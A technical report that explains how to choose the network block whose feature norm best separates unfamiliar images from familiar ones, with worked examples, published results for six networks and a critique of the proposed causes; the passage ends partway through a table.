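# Choosing the network layer at which feature norm best separates unfamiliar inputs

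## Background: feature norms, blocks and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying unfamiliar inputs, meaning those that do not resemble a model's training data. An image classifier assigns every image to one of a fixed list of classes. If the classes are ten kinds of animal and vehicle, it will label a photograph of a house number as, for example, a frog or a truck, often with high confidence. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and flags such images. The literature calls familiar inputs in-distribution (ID).

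A network's activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another, tend to be larger for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. Some detectors therefore measure the size, or norm, of a set of activations, usually as the square root of the sum of their squares, and treat a small norm as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. This sign is more reliable at some layers than at others. In *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022) found networks whose final stage produces large activations for almost any image, while the stage just before it still separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

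### The task and its rules

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, set out the tasks and measures that much later work adopted. They fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that it gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%, so the probability cannot be trusted as a measure of confidence. But unfamiliar inputs usually got lower probabilities than familiar ones, so ranking inputs by probability still helps to separate the two.

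A detector of this kind computes one score per input and compares it with a threshold. Inputs at or above the threshold count as familiar, and the rest count as unfamiliar. The threshold comes from familiar data alone and is usually chosen so that 95% of that data counts as familiar.

Yu and colleagues work under two further restrictions. They do not retrain the network, so their method is "post hoc", meaning that it can be applied to a network somebody else has trained, and it does not change classification accuracy. They also use no real unfamiliar images, since nobody knows in advance what will turn up in use. Other researchers have been less strict about this second restriction. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tuned their detector on 1,000 images held out from each unfamiliar test set, though they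 report that the choice of tuning images matters little.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects to detecting unfamiliar inputs with scores computed from a classifier's features or outputs, because these scores measure whether an input produces atypical features or an unconfident prediction, not whether it comes from another distribution. No threshold can correct the errors that result. Feature norms have the same problem, since an unfamiliar image that happens to excite the network's filters strongly will be accepted as familiar. A better choice of layer can make such cases rarer, but there is no reason to expect it to eliminate them.

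### One image through a convolutional network

Yu and colleagues trained ResNet18, a widely used image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. An image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input, and each filter produces a new grid with high values where the input matches the filter's pattern. Each grid is called a channel, and the stack of all channels at a given point in the network is the feature map. The network then applies an activation function, the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

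A block is a group of layers. In VGG, an older and simpler design, Yu and colleagues count each convolution and its activation as a block. In ResNet, a block is a residual block, which has a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. Each block in ResNet18 contains two convolutions, each with a rescaling step called batch normalization.

ResNet18 has eight residual blocks. According to the supplement to *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, the first two produce feature maps with 64 channels at 32×32 resolution, the next two 128 channels at 16×16, the next two 256 at 8×8, and the last two 512 at 4×4. Early filters respond to edges and simple textures, and later ones respond to larger, more meaningful patterns.

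After the eighth block, a pooling step averages each 4×4 grid to a single number, which leaves a feature vector of 512 numbers. The classifier itself is one linear layer with a weight vector for each class. Multiplying each feature by the class's corresponding weight and summing the results gives that class's logit, or raw score. The softmax function then turns the ten logits into probabilities that add up to one.

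In most of the literature, the penultimate layer is the feature vector fed to the classifier, which is the pooled output of the last block. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) uses the term this way, for a vector of 512 values in ResNet18. Yu and colleagues use "penultimate block" for the block before the last, the seventh of eight in ResNet18. Readers could confuse the two terms and think that both papers recommend the same place, but their recommendations are one block apart. This report uses "penultimate layer" in its common sense and calls the seventh block the second-to-last block, or N-1, where N is the number of blocks.

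### Why the length of the feature vector matters

A logit is a dot product, so it splits into three factors:

vᵢ = ‖f‖ · ‖Wᵢ‖ · cos θᵢ

Here f is the feature vector, Wᵢ is the weight vector of class i, the double bars stand for the norm, and θᵢ is the angle between f and Wᵢ. Many networks also add a small constant per class, which the formula leaves out. The cosine measures how well the image's features line up with the class. The norm of f is the same for every class, so it scales all the logits equally.

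Suppose there are three classes with weight vectors of length 1, and an image whose features have cosines of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1 with them. Only the norm of f changes from row to row:

| Norm of f | Logits | Largest softmax probability | Log of the summed exponentials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.6, 0.6, −0.2 | 0.65 | 2.03 |
| 5 | 4.0, 1.5, −0.5 | 0.91 | 4.09 |
| 10 | 8.0, 3.0, −1.0 | 0.993 | 8.01 |
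| 20 | 16.0, 6.0, −2.0 | 0.99995 | 16.00 |

The image matches class one no more clearly in the bottom row than in the top row, but its probability rises from 65% to near certainty. Yu and colleagues add that training encourages this. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the probability of the correct class approaches 1.0, and lengthening the feature vector is one way to raise that probability. When an unfamiliar image produces a long feature vector, the length makes its prediction confident too.

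### Measuring a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure here because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel explain, a detector that never flags anything will still be highly accurate if nearly all inputs are familiar. Two other measures are standard.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so random scores give 50% on average. For example, if five familiar images score 10, 9, 8, 6 and 4, and five unfamiliar ones score 7, 5, 3, 2 and 1, there are 25 pairs to compare. The familiar images with 10, 9 and 8 score higher than all five unfamiliar ones, the 6 is higher than four of them, and the 4 is higher than three. The familiar image scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, so AUROC is 88%.

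FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold lets 95% of familiar ones through, so lower is better. With only five familiar images, all five must pass, which puts the threshold at 4. The unfamiliar images at 7 and 5 then pass as well, so FPR95 is 40%.

If the 4 and the 5 swap places, AUROC rises modestly to 92%, while FPR95 halves to 20%. FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring familiar images, which is one reason two methods with similar AUROC can have very different FPR95.

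### The scores to beat

Five earlier scores recur as comparisons:

- Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, is simply the probability of the winning class.
- ODIN, from Liang and colleagues, divides the logits by a large constant, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the winning probability, and then takes that probability as the score.
- The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, as in the last column of the table above.
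- ReAct, from Sun and colleagues, caps every entry of the feature vector, typically at the 90th percentile of activations on familiar data, before computing another score such as energy.
- DICE, which Sun and Li (2021) introduced in *DICE*, keeps only the classifier weights that contribute most on the training data and computes the energy from those.

The table shows why energy often beats MSP. As the norm rises from 10 to 20, the softmax probability barely changes because it is already close to its maximum, while the energy score doubles. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and a picture of a house number have softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Energy is still a common starting point. *TriScore* (2026), for instance, subtracts each class's average logit before computing energy, then combines the result with other signals.

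All five scores are computed from the logits, so they depend on the output of the last block. If that block responds strongly to every input, all five scores are affected. ReAct and DICE can be seen as fixes for this problem.

### The test images

For a CIFAR-10 network, Yu and colleagues use the same six unfamiliar sets as Liu and colleagues. SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs, Textures contains surfaces and patterns, and Places365 contains scenes. The other three go back to Liang and colleagues, who took 10,000 scene images from the LSUN collection and made two versions, one by cutting out random 32×32 patches (LSUN crop) and one by shrinking the whole image (LSUN resize). The two versions look quite different, since a patch shows only a bit of wall or sky, while a shrunken image shows a whole room. iSUN is a set of 8,925 scene photographs, also shrunk.

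For networks that classify images into ImageNet's thousand classes, the four usual sets of unfamiliar images are iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals), SUN and Places (both scenes), and Textures. *MOS* (2021) selected categories that would not overlap with ImageNet's, such as badlands, glaciers and rice paddies. Yu and colleagues still noticed ImageNet objects in some of the "unfamiliar" images, including a tench and a king penguin. *In or Out?* (2023) found that such mislabelled images had made many detectors look worse than they were, so absolute error rates on ImageNet deserve some caution.

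How unfamiliar an image is also matters. The *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022) calls data "near" if it differs from the training set only in meaning, and "far" if it also differs plainly in style or domain. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which both show everyday objects from other classes. The far sets are SVHN, Textures and Places365, and *Distilling the Unknown to Unveil Certainty* (2023) also classes LSUN and iSUN as far. By this definition, none of the six sets that Yu and colleagues use for CIFAR-10 is near.

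That omission probably makes the results look better than they should. With a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, *OODD* (2025) reports that the energy score reaches an AUROC of 87.6% and an FPR95 of 61.3% on near data, against 91.2% and 41.7% on far data. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, however, the same score does slightly better on the near group (80.9% against 79.8% AUROC), so the labels are not a perfect guide to difficulty. ImageNet's classes are so varied that *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) considers a split by meaning ambiguous. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes the ImageNet split as based on measured detection difficulty, so "near" there partly means "hard for existing detectors".

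### Smaller norms, but at which layer?

Researchers had observed that unfamiliar inputs have smaller feature norms before they used this pattern to choose a layer. For the observation, Yu and colleagues cite Dhamija, Günther and Boult's *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018), among others. In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Chai and colleagues describe the same pattern in face recognition, where the norm also tracks image quality, and in person search, where it distinguishes people from the background. They also found that the gap remains when training shrinks all the norms, so it does not depend on the feature vectors growing longer.

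These findings leave open which layer to measure. In earlier work, Sun and colleagues found that early layers barely distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images, because edges and simple textures occur in nearly every photograph, and that ReAct works best on the penultimate layer. But in that layer they found a few units with unusually high activations on unfamiliar images, which push the norm up. The best layer for capping activations can therefore be a poor one for measuring their size.

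Park and colleagues also report better detection in deeper layers, based on measurements at layers 5, 9, 13 and 17. If the network was a ResNet18, as in their neighbouring experiments, those layers are the ends of blocks two, four, six and eight, and the measurements skip the second-to-last block, which ends at layer 15. Yu and colleagues did measure that block in a ResNet18. They found that the norms of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap heavily at the last block but are clearly separated one block earlier.

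## How the norm gap forms along the network and shrinks at the last block

To see where the separation appears, Yu and colleagues measured the norm after every block of a network trained on CIFAR-10. Their measure, FeatureNorm, is the norm of the positive activations in each channel, averaged over the channels of the block.

Norms from different blocks are not comparable. In ResNet18, a channel has 32×32 = 1,024 entries in the first block and 16 in the last, so a channel filled with ones has a norm of 32 in the first block and 4 in the last. The useful comparison is between familiar and unfamiliar images at the same block. How the result changes with depth depends on the kind of unfamiliar image.

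### Simple, busy and ordinary images

House numbers from SVHN have smaller norms than CIFAR-10 images at every block except the last. There they rise, and the two groups overlap.

The shrunken scenes of LSUN resize have larger norms than familiar CIFAR-10 images in shallow blocks and smaller norms in deeper blocks. At the depth where the two groups cross, the norm barely separates them. Before that depth, a detector that treats a small norm as a sign of unfamiliarity would rate these scenes as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images, and its AUROC would drop below 50%.

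Feature norm separates Places365 scenes from familiar images only weakly, even at a good block. At the second-to-last block of ResNet18, the FPR95 is 63% for Places365, compared with 27% for LSUN resize and 7% for SVHN.

Reversals like the one in shallow blocks also occur with energy scores. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports detection results for each intermediate layer of a ResNet18, using an energy computed from that layer. Some of the layers that separated the groups best gave the unfamiliar images lower energy, which normally marks an input as familiar. Using such a layer for detection requires knowing the direction of the gap in advance. The paper also found that the layer with the strongest response tends to differ between unfamiliar sets, as the three profiles above suggest.

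### Image complexity

Yu and colleagues explain these profiles by what the filters respond to. Edges activate the shallow filters whatever the image shows, and the shrunken rooms of LSUN resize have a lot of contrast between neighbouring pixels. These images contain few of the larger patterns that activate the deep filters, so their early lead in norm disappears. A house number is mostly flat colour with a few strokes, so it activates the shallow filters only weakly, and the shortfall accumulates from block to block. Places365 images have about as much detail as CIFAR-10 images and differ mainly in what they show, so the two sets have similar norms in the early blocks.

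Yu and colleagues take their definition of "detail" from *MOOD* (Lin, Dutta Roy and Li, 2021), which measures an image's complexity as the number of bits it takes up after lossless compression, for example as a PNG file. Flat regions compress better than busy ones. *MOOD* ranks ten unfamiliar sets from simplest to most complex: MNIST, K-MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, LSUN crop, SVHN, Textures, STL10, Places365, iSUN and LSUN resize. The first three are small greyscale pictures of digits, Japanese characters and clothes, and STL10 contains everyday objects.

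To save computation, Lin and colleagues used a network with five exits, each with its own classifier, and sent every image to one exit according to its complexity. They chose the exit by dividing the image's compressed size by that of the most complex familiar image, multiplying by five and rounding up. An image at 45% of the maximum therefore leaves at exit 3, and any image above 80% leaves at exit 5. At the chosen exit they computed the energy score and subtracted its average over familiar images, because raw energy scores differ between exits and one threshold would not have fitted all of them.

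The idea was that easy cases need little processing. A grey digit looks wrong to a classifier of colour photographs as soon as the network has registered colour. This held up in their tests: the best exit was early for simple sets such as Fashion-MNIST and late for complex ones such as iSUN. Their results for images sent to a fixed exit, averaged over the ten sets with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, are also an early sighting of trouble at the end of a network:

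| Exit | Classification accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 65.4% | 77.7% | 70.8% |
| 2 | 71.2% | 83.1% | 57.2% |
| 3 | 74.3% | 84.7% | 57.8% |
| 4 | 75.1% | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 5 | 75.4% | 84.5% | 59.2% |

Classification improves through exit 5, but detection peaks at exit 4 and then drops by less than one point of AUROC, much less than Yu and colleagues found. Choosing the exit by complexity gave 85.1%, about as good as the best fixed exit, and used roughly a quarter less computation than running every image to the end.

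Lin and colleagues also tried dropping the complexity measure and rejecting an image at the first exit where its score fell below that exit's threshold. FPR95 rose to 66%. So having several depths available does not help much without a way to tell which depth suits the image.

These results support the norm profiles only indirectly. Lin and colleagues trained a classifier at every exit, whereas the early blocks of an ordinary ResNet18 only feed the next block. They also measured energy rather than norms. The pattern still carries over, with simple images standing out early and busy ones late.

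Yu and colleagues also argue that a network with few deep blocks can't fully remove the excess norm that a busy image produces in the early blocks. With VGG11, ResNet18 and WRN28 (a WideResNet with 28 layers), FPR95 on LSUN resize is 71%, 27% and 8%, measured at the block they chose for each network. These results fit the claim but don't isolate depth, because VGG11 and ResNet18 both have eight blocks by the paper's count, and the networks also differ in width, normalization and accuracy (91%, 95% and 96% on CIFAR-10).

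### Why unfamiliar images excite the last block

Complexity explains why the gap opens and why it opens late for some images, but not why images of house numbers activate almost nothing in the first seven blocks and then suddenly activate the eighth. Yu and colleagues attribute that jump to the training loss, batch normalization and the shortcuts in residual blocks.

The training loss never quite stops pushing feature vectors to grow longer. In the three-class example, the loss falls from 0.43 to 0.09, 0.007 and 0.00005 as the feature vector's length grows from 2 to 5, 10 and 20. This pressure acts most directly on the last block, whose pooled output is that vector. Earlier blocks affect the logits only through later ones, which can rescale the earlier blocks' output. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights and was used to train all three CIFAR-10 networks, limits this growth but does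 not remove the pressure.

This argument is not enough on its own. Training lengthens the vectors of training images, which do not include house numbers, and Yu and colleagues cite the same pressure elsewhere in their paper to explain why unseen images have *smaller* norms. The last block can respond to everything only if filters that grew strong on familiar images also fire on unfamiliar ones.

Sun and colleagues, who found the outsized units in the penultimate layer, also suggested a cause for them. In their ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, every unit had nearly the same average activation on familiar images. On all four unfamiliar sets, the averages varied widely between units, and a few were far higher than the rest.

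These outsized activations seem to matter mainly at the end of the network. ResNet-50 has four groups of blocks. When Sun and colleagues capped activations after the first, second or third group, FPR95 was 85%, 76% and 64% respectively, all worse than the 58% without a cap. Capping after the fourth group lowered it to 31%.

Their suggested cause is batch normalization. During training, this step keeps a running estimate of each unit's mean and variance over the training set. At test time it standardizes every activation z with those stored numbers:

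BatchNorm(z) = γ · (z − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

The network learns γ and β, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a unit has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on familiar images, but a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 on some unfamiliar set. If an unfamiliar image produces a 5, normalizing it with the familiar statistics gives (5 − 1)/0.5 = 8, far outside the normal range. The unfamiliar set's own statistics would give (5 − 3)/2 = 1.

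Sun and colleagues tested this thought experiment on the real network by recomputing the normalization statistics on batches of unfamiliar images, and the outsized activations disappeared. The AUROC of the energy score rose from 90% to 99.6% on iNaturalist, from 83–86% to over 98% on the two scene sets, and from 86% to 91% on Textures. This method can't be deployed because it requires knowing in advance which images are unfamiliar. Part of the improved separation may also come from passing familiar and unfamiliar images through different normalizations. But the disappearance of the outsized activations is good evidence that mismatched statistics produce them in this network.

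It is less clear that the same thing happens in the CIFAR-10 networks. A few very large units lengthen the feature vector a lot, because the norm squares each entry, but they have much less effect on FeatureNorm, which averages over channels. Leaving pooling aside, if ten channels each have a norm of 1, the vector's length is 3.2 and the average is 1. If one channel has a norm of 10 and the others are zero, the length is 10 but the average is still 1. So when FeatureNorm at the last block rises to the familiar level, either a few channels are enormous or, more plausibly, many channels respond. Yu and colleagues also found that capping made detection worse on their CIFAR-10 WRN28, raising the energy score's average FPR95 from 29% to 86%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few very large units were the main problem there.

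The third factor is the shortcut, which passes a block's input straight to its output. Excess norm that arises in one block therefore tends to carry into the next unless the convolutional branch cancels it.

The two versions of the paper explain this differently for ResNet18. In the 2022 preprint, Yu and colleagues describe the output of batch normalization as joining the shortcut, and argue that its large values, which no ReLU has trimmed, push up the norm. In the conference version, they describe the output of the ReLU as joining the shortcut, which would mean that no activation could shrink between two blocks of the same resolution. For example, if an activation of 2 arrives on the shortcut and the branch computes −1.5, the sum is 0.5 without a ReLU, but the activation stays at 2 if a ReLU first turns the −1.5 into 0. The preprint's description is correct for the standard ResNet design,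 where the final ReLU comes after the addition and the branch can therefore subtract. Yu and colleagues also argue for the whole explanation outright in the preprint but present it as a hypothesis in the conference version.

In any version, shortcuts can only carry forward an excess that already exists. This fits LSUN resize, whose large norms in the shallow blocks could persist. But SVHN's norms are low at the seventh block, so their rise must happen inside the eighth and last block.

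### The block-order experiment

WRN28 arranges its layers differently from ResNet18. Its blocks apply batch normalization and the ReLU before each convolution (BN-ReLU-Conv) instead of after it (Conv-BN-ReLU). The branch then ends in a convolution, whose output can be negative and, according to Yu and colleagues, should be small for unfamiliar images because they excite the filters less. To test whether the order matters, they trained a second ResNet18 with WRN28's order and compared FPR95, averaged over five runs:

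| Unfamiliar set | Conv-BN-ReLU | BN-ReLU-Conv | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 7.13 | 6.92 | −0.21 |
| Textures | 31.18 | 36.89 | +5.71 |
| LSUN crop | 0.07 | 0.50 | +0.43 |
| LSUN resize | 27.08 | 17.93 | −9.15 |
| iSUN | 26.02 | 14.62 | −11.40 |
| Places365 | 62.54 | 49.30 | −13.24 |
| Average | 25.67 | 21.03 | −4.64 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from LSUN resize, iSUN and Places365, the three most complex of the six datasets by Lin and colleagues' ranking. This would be expected if the usual order lets an early excess persist. Textures gets worse, which would not be expected from this explanation, and SVHN and LSUN crop were already so close to zero that they could hardly improve.

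However, the experiment is weak evidence about the last block. The figures for the ordinary order are identical to the main ResNet18 results, which come from the second-to-last block, so the table shows that block order affects how well a good block works. Yu and colleagues put the table under a heading that blames block structure for overconfidence, but they do not report the result for the last block of the reordered network, which would be the most relevant figure. Both networks also contain batch normalization, so the comparison concerns its position and cannot show what happens without it.

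### Networks that do not fit

Networks without batch normalization are a better test of the batch-normalization account. In their supplement, Yu and colleagues list the structure of every block in the six networks they used and the gap between training images and shuffled copies at each block. The table gives the block where that gap is widest.

| Network | Trained on | Batch normalization | Block with the widest gap |
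| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | after convolution | 7 of 8 |
| WRN28 | CIFAR-10 | before convolution | 11 of 12 |
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | none | 6 of 8 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | after convolution | 15 of 16 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | none | 13 of 13 |
| MobileNetV3 | ImageNet | after convolution | 17 of 17 |

VGG11's norm gap peaks two blocks before the end, earlier than in any of the residual networks, and then shrinks. Neither mismatched statistics nor residual addition can explain this, because VGG11 has no batch normalization or shortcuts, only convolutions, ReLUs and pooling. VGG11's other CIFAR-10 scores also improve when Yu and colleagues replace the last block's norm with the chosen block's, so the problem in its last block is real and the shuffled images are not misleading here.

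WRN28's norm gap still narrows at the last block, even though the network has the order that is supposed to be better. Its ratio of original to shuffled norms falls from 1.36 to 1.28, a smaller decline than ResNet18's, from 1.11 to 0.97, so the order may well soften the problem.

Batch normalization is not enough to make the last block separate unfamiliar inputs less well than an earlier one. MobileNetV3 uses it throughout and performs best at the last block. The type of training data does not determine whether this happens either, since ResNet50 and VGG16 were both trained on ImageNet and only ResNet50 performs better one block earlier.

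Sun and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about outsized activations. They examined ImageNet networks trained with GroupNorm or WeightNorm instead of batch normalization. GroupNorm standardizes each image using only its own activations, and WeightNorm rescales the weights instead. Neither stores training-data statistics that could be mismatched to unfamiliar images. These images still produced erratic activations in both cases, and capping activations still helped, lowering average FPR95 from 66% to 52% with GroupNorm and from 50% to 27% with WeightNorm. They explain these cases only by arguing that any network adapts to its training data and behaves abnormally on other data. This is probably true, but it doesn't explain which layer should be affected.

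Yu and colleagues also tried adding up the norms of the two or three blocks with the widest gaps. Three blocks did poorly, which they attribute to the last block being "overconfident about any inputs". This explanation fits ResNet18, where adding the sixth block to the seventh lowered average FPR95 from 28% to 21%, and adding the eighth and last block raised it to 25%. It fits WRN28 less well. By their own ranking, the last block of WRN28 is already in the pair, which scored 19% against 14% for the best block alone. Adding the tenth block as the third raised FPR95 further, to 31%. So the last block of WRN28 is worse than the one before it, but not obviously worse than the tenth.

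The remaining causes each apply to some of the networks. Mismatched statistics explain much of the trouble in ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and shortcuts and block order plausibly explain why busy images keep a large norm in ResNet18. The loss pressure applies to all six networks, including the two whose last block works best, so it cannot explain why they differ. None of these causes explains why the last block fails in VGG11 but not in VGG16, which is built on the same plan. The two differ in depth, image size, number of classes and training recipe, and Yu and colleagues did not vary these one at a time. A rival explanation is that, in the networks that fail, the features of each class have already collapsed to nearly a point before the last block.

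The last layers can also work well. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) tested layers one by one in the zero-shot setting, where a model judges images without further training on the familiar classes. Most architectures did best near the final layer, and picking a single earlier layer brought "at best, marginal and inconsistent improvements".

### Confidence far from the training data

A mathematical result also seems to offer a more general explanation. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost any input x, multiplying x by a large enough number makes a ReLU network as confident as one likes.

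For any fixed pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. These patterns divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. A straight line outward from the origin crosses some of these regions and eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes share exactly the same rate, one class's logit eventually exceeds all the others by a margin that keeps growing. With two classes, if the leading logit gains 0.3 on the other for each unit of scaling, the margin is 3 at a scale of 10, which gives a probability of 95%, and 9 at a scale of 30, which gives 99.99%.

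The same reasoning applies to feature norms, although Hein and colleagues do not discuss them. The activations inside the network are also linear in the outermost region, so in general they grow without limit along the line. A detector that treats a large norm as a sign of a familiar input would accept an input far along the line with full confidence.

Natural images, however, do not lie far out in this sense. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no photograph can be ten times brighter than the brightest training image, and Hein and colleagues state that the theorem "does not directly apply" to images. When they scaled up random noise, their CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence at a median scaling of 8.1, well outside the range of valid images. After they clipped the scaled noise back to valid pixel values, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of it. At a scaling of 8,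 though, about seven in eight values hit the maximum, so the clipped images are nearly white with coloured specks. This shows that a valid image can produce extreme confidence, but it is little evidence about photographs.

On actual photographs, the same network's confidence was much less extreme, averaging 95% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80% on SVHN, 76% on CIFAR-100 and 74% on LSUN classrooms. The last three averages are too high for images outside all ten classes, but they are well below the limit in the theorem.

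The theorem also does little to help choose a layer. Its logic applies to the activations of every block, including the seventh and eighth, yet images of house numbers get small norms from one of those two blocks and large norms from the other.

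## Computing the norm of a block and choosing the block by a ratio

Since the theorem does not determine which layer to use, Yu and colleagues choose it by measuring the trained network. For each block, they compute the NormRatio, which is the ratio of its FeatureNorm on training images to its FeatureNorm on shuffled copies of those images. They use the block with the highest NormRatio to detect unfamiliar inputs.

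### From a feature map to one number

Let z be a block's feature map, with M channels of W × H numbers each. Computing FeatureNorm takes three steps:

1. Replace every negative number with zero.
2. In each channel, square the remaining numbers, add them up and take the square root.
3. Average the results over the channels.

In symbols, the norm of channel i and the FeatureNorm of image x at block B are:

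aᵢ = √( Σ max(zᵢ(w, h), 0)² ), summed over all positions (w, h)

FeatureNorm(x; B) = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_M) / M

Here is an example with two channels of 2×2 numbers, for an image and its shuffled copy:

| | Channel 1 | Norm | Channel 2 | Norm | FeatureNorm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image | (3, 0, 0, 4) | 5 | (−2, 1, 2, 2) | 3 | 4 |
| Shuffled copy | (3, −1, 0, 0) | 3 | (0, 1, −5, 0) | 1 | 2 |

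In the image's second channel, the −2 becomes 0 and the norm is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. In the copy's second channel, only the 1 remains.

Yu and colleagues remove negative numbers because they take them to mean that a filter is inactive. This step creates most of the gap in the example. If the negative numbers stayed in, the −5 would count as strong activation, and the averages would be 4.3 for the image and 4.1 for the copy.

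In a real network, the effect of the step depends on whether the blocks end in a ReLU. In VGG and the standard ResNet, the closing ReLU has already removed the negative numbers. WRN28's blocks and most of MobileNetV3's have no closing ReLU, so their outputs contain negative numbers.

FeatureNorm also depends on how activation is distributed within a channel. The channels (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both average 1, so they contribute the same number to the pooled feature vector, but their norms are 4 and 2. A channel with one strong response therefore raises FeatureNorm more than a channel with the same total spread evenly, and two images with identical feature vectors can have different FeatureNorms at the last block.

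FeatureNorm at the selected block needs a threshold, γ. To accept 95% of familiar images, one can sort the FeatureNorms of 1,000 of them and use the 51st smallest as γ, which leaves 950 at or above it. If γ were 3, the image in the example would pass and its shuffled copy would not. Images that the network did not train on are safer for setting γ, because the network may respond more strongly to its training images, and a threshold based on those would then reject more than 5% of new familiar images.

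### The selection algorithm

The obvious way to choose a block would be to compare familiar and unfamiliar images at every block, but Yu and colleagues allow themselves no unfamiliar images. Their stand-ins are training images cut into a 3×3 grid of tiles and put back together in random order. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Start with the blocks B₁ to B_N of a trained network and its training images x₁ to x_I.
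2. Make a shuffled copy x̂ᵢ of each training image xᵢ.
3. At each block Bₙ, divide the FeatureNorm of each image by that of its copy: R(n, i) = FeatureNorm(xᵢ; Bₙ) / FeatureNorm(x̂ᵢ; Bₙ).
4. Average these ratios over all images. The result, Rₙ, is the NormRatio of block n.
5. Return the block with the largest Rₙ.

The image in the example has a ratio of 4 / 2 = 2. If it were the only training image, the block's NormRatio would be 2.

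The published algorithm takes class labels as input but never uses them, so unlabelled familiar images would also work. It needs little computation because one pass through the network gives the norms at every block. For CIFAR-10, the 50,000 training images and their copies require 100,000 passes, which are done only once per network.

Dividing the norms makes blocks comparable despite their different resolutions. Multiplying all of a block's activations by ten would change the difference between two norms but not their ratio. *EOOD* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) also uses shuffled images to choose a block, but it scores blocks using conditional entropy and average absolute differences, each divided by the largest difference at that block.

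A NormRatio above 1 means that the block tends to produce larger norms for real training images than for shuffled copies of them. Below 1, the shuffled copies tend to have larger norms, so a detector at that block would tend to rate them as more familiar than the real images.

### The ratios in six networks

The supplement by Yu and colleagues gives the NormRatio of every block in the six networks they used. The first three networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and their ratios are averages over five training runs. The other three are single networks trained on ImageNet. The highest ratio in each column is in bold.

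| Block | ResNet18 | WRN28 | VGG11 | ResNet50 | VGG16 | MobileNetV3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.47 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.02 | 0.94 | **1.77** | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
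| 7 | **1.11** | 0.98 | 1.56 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.48 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 1.09 |
| 9 | | 1.04 | | 0.96 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| 10 | | 1.16 | | 0.97 | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| 11 | | **1.36** | | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 12 | | 1.28 | | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 13 | | | | 0.95 | **1.13** | 0.99 |
| 14 | | | | 0.98 | | 1.02 |
| 15 | | | | **1.04** | | 1.02 |
| 16 | | | | 0.93 | | 1.18 |
| 17 | | | | | | **1.37** |

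The shallow blocks in five of the networks have ratios below 1, probably because shuffling adds edges where the tiles meet and shallow filters respond to edges. MobileNetV3 does not fit this explanation, since its first four ratios lie between 1.14 and 1.21. Its third block has the second-highest ratio in the network.

The last block's ratio is below 1 in ResNet18 and ResNet50, so its norm is larger for shuffled images than for real ones. VGG11's last block has a ratio of 1.48, higher than that of any block in the other five networks, but the algorithm chooses the sixth block instead, because its ratio is 1.77.

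The main paper by Yu and colleagues names the selected blocks differently from the supplement, so the next table gives both:

| Network | Selected block | Name in the main paper | Its ratio | Next highest ratio | Last block's ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | 7 of 8 | Block 4.1 | 1.11 | 1.02 (block 6) | 0.97 |
| WRN28 | 11 of 12 | Block 3.3 | 1.36 | 1.28 (block 12) | 1.28 |
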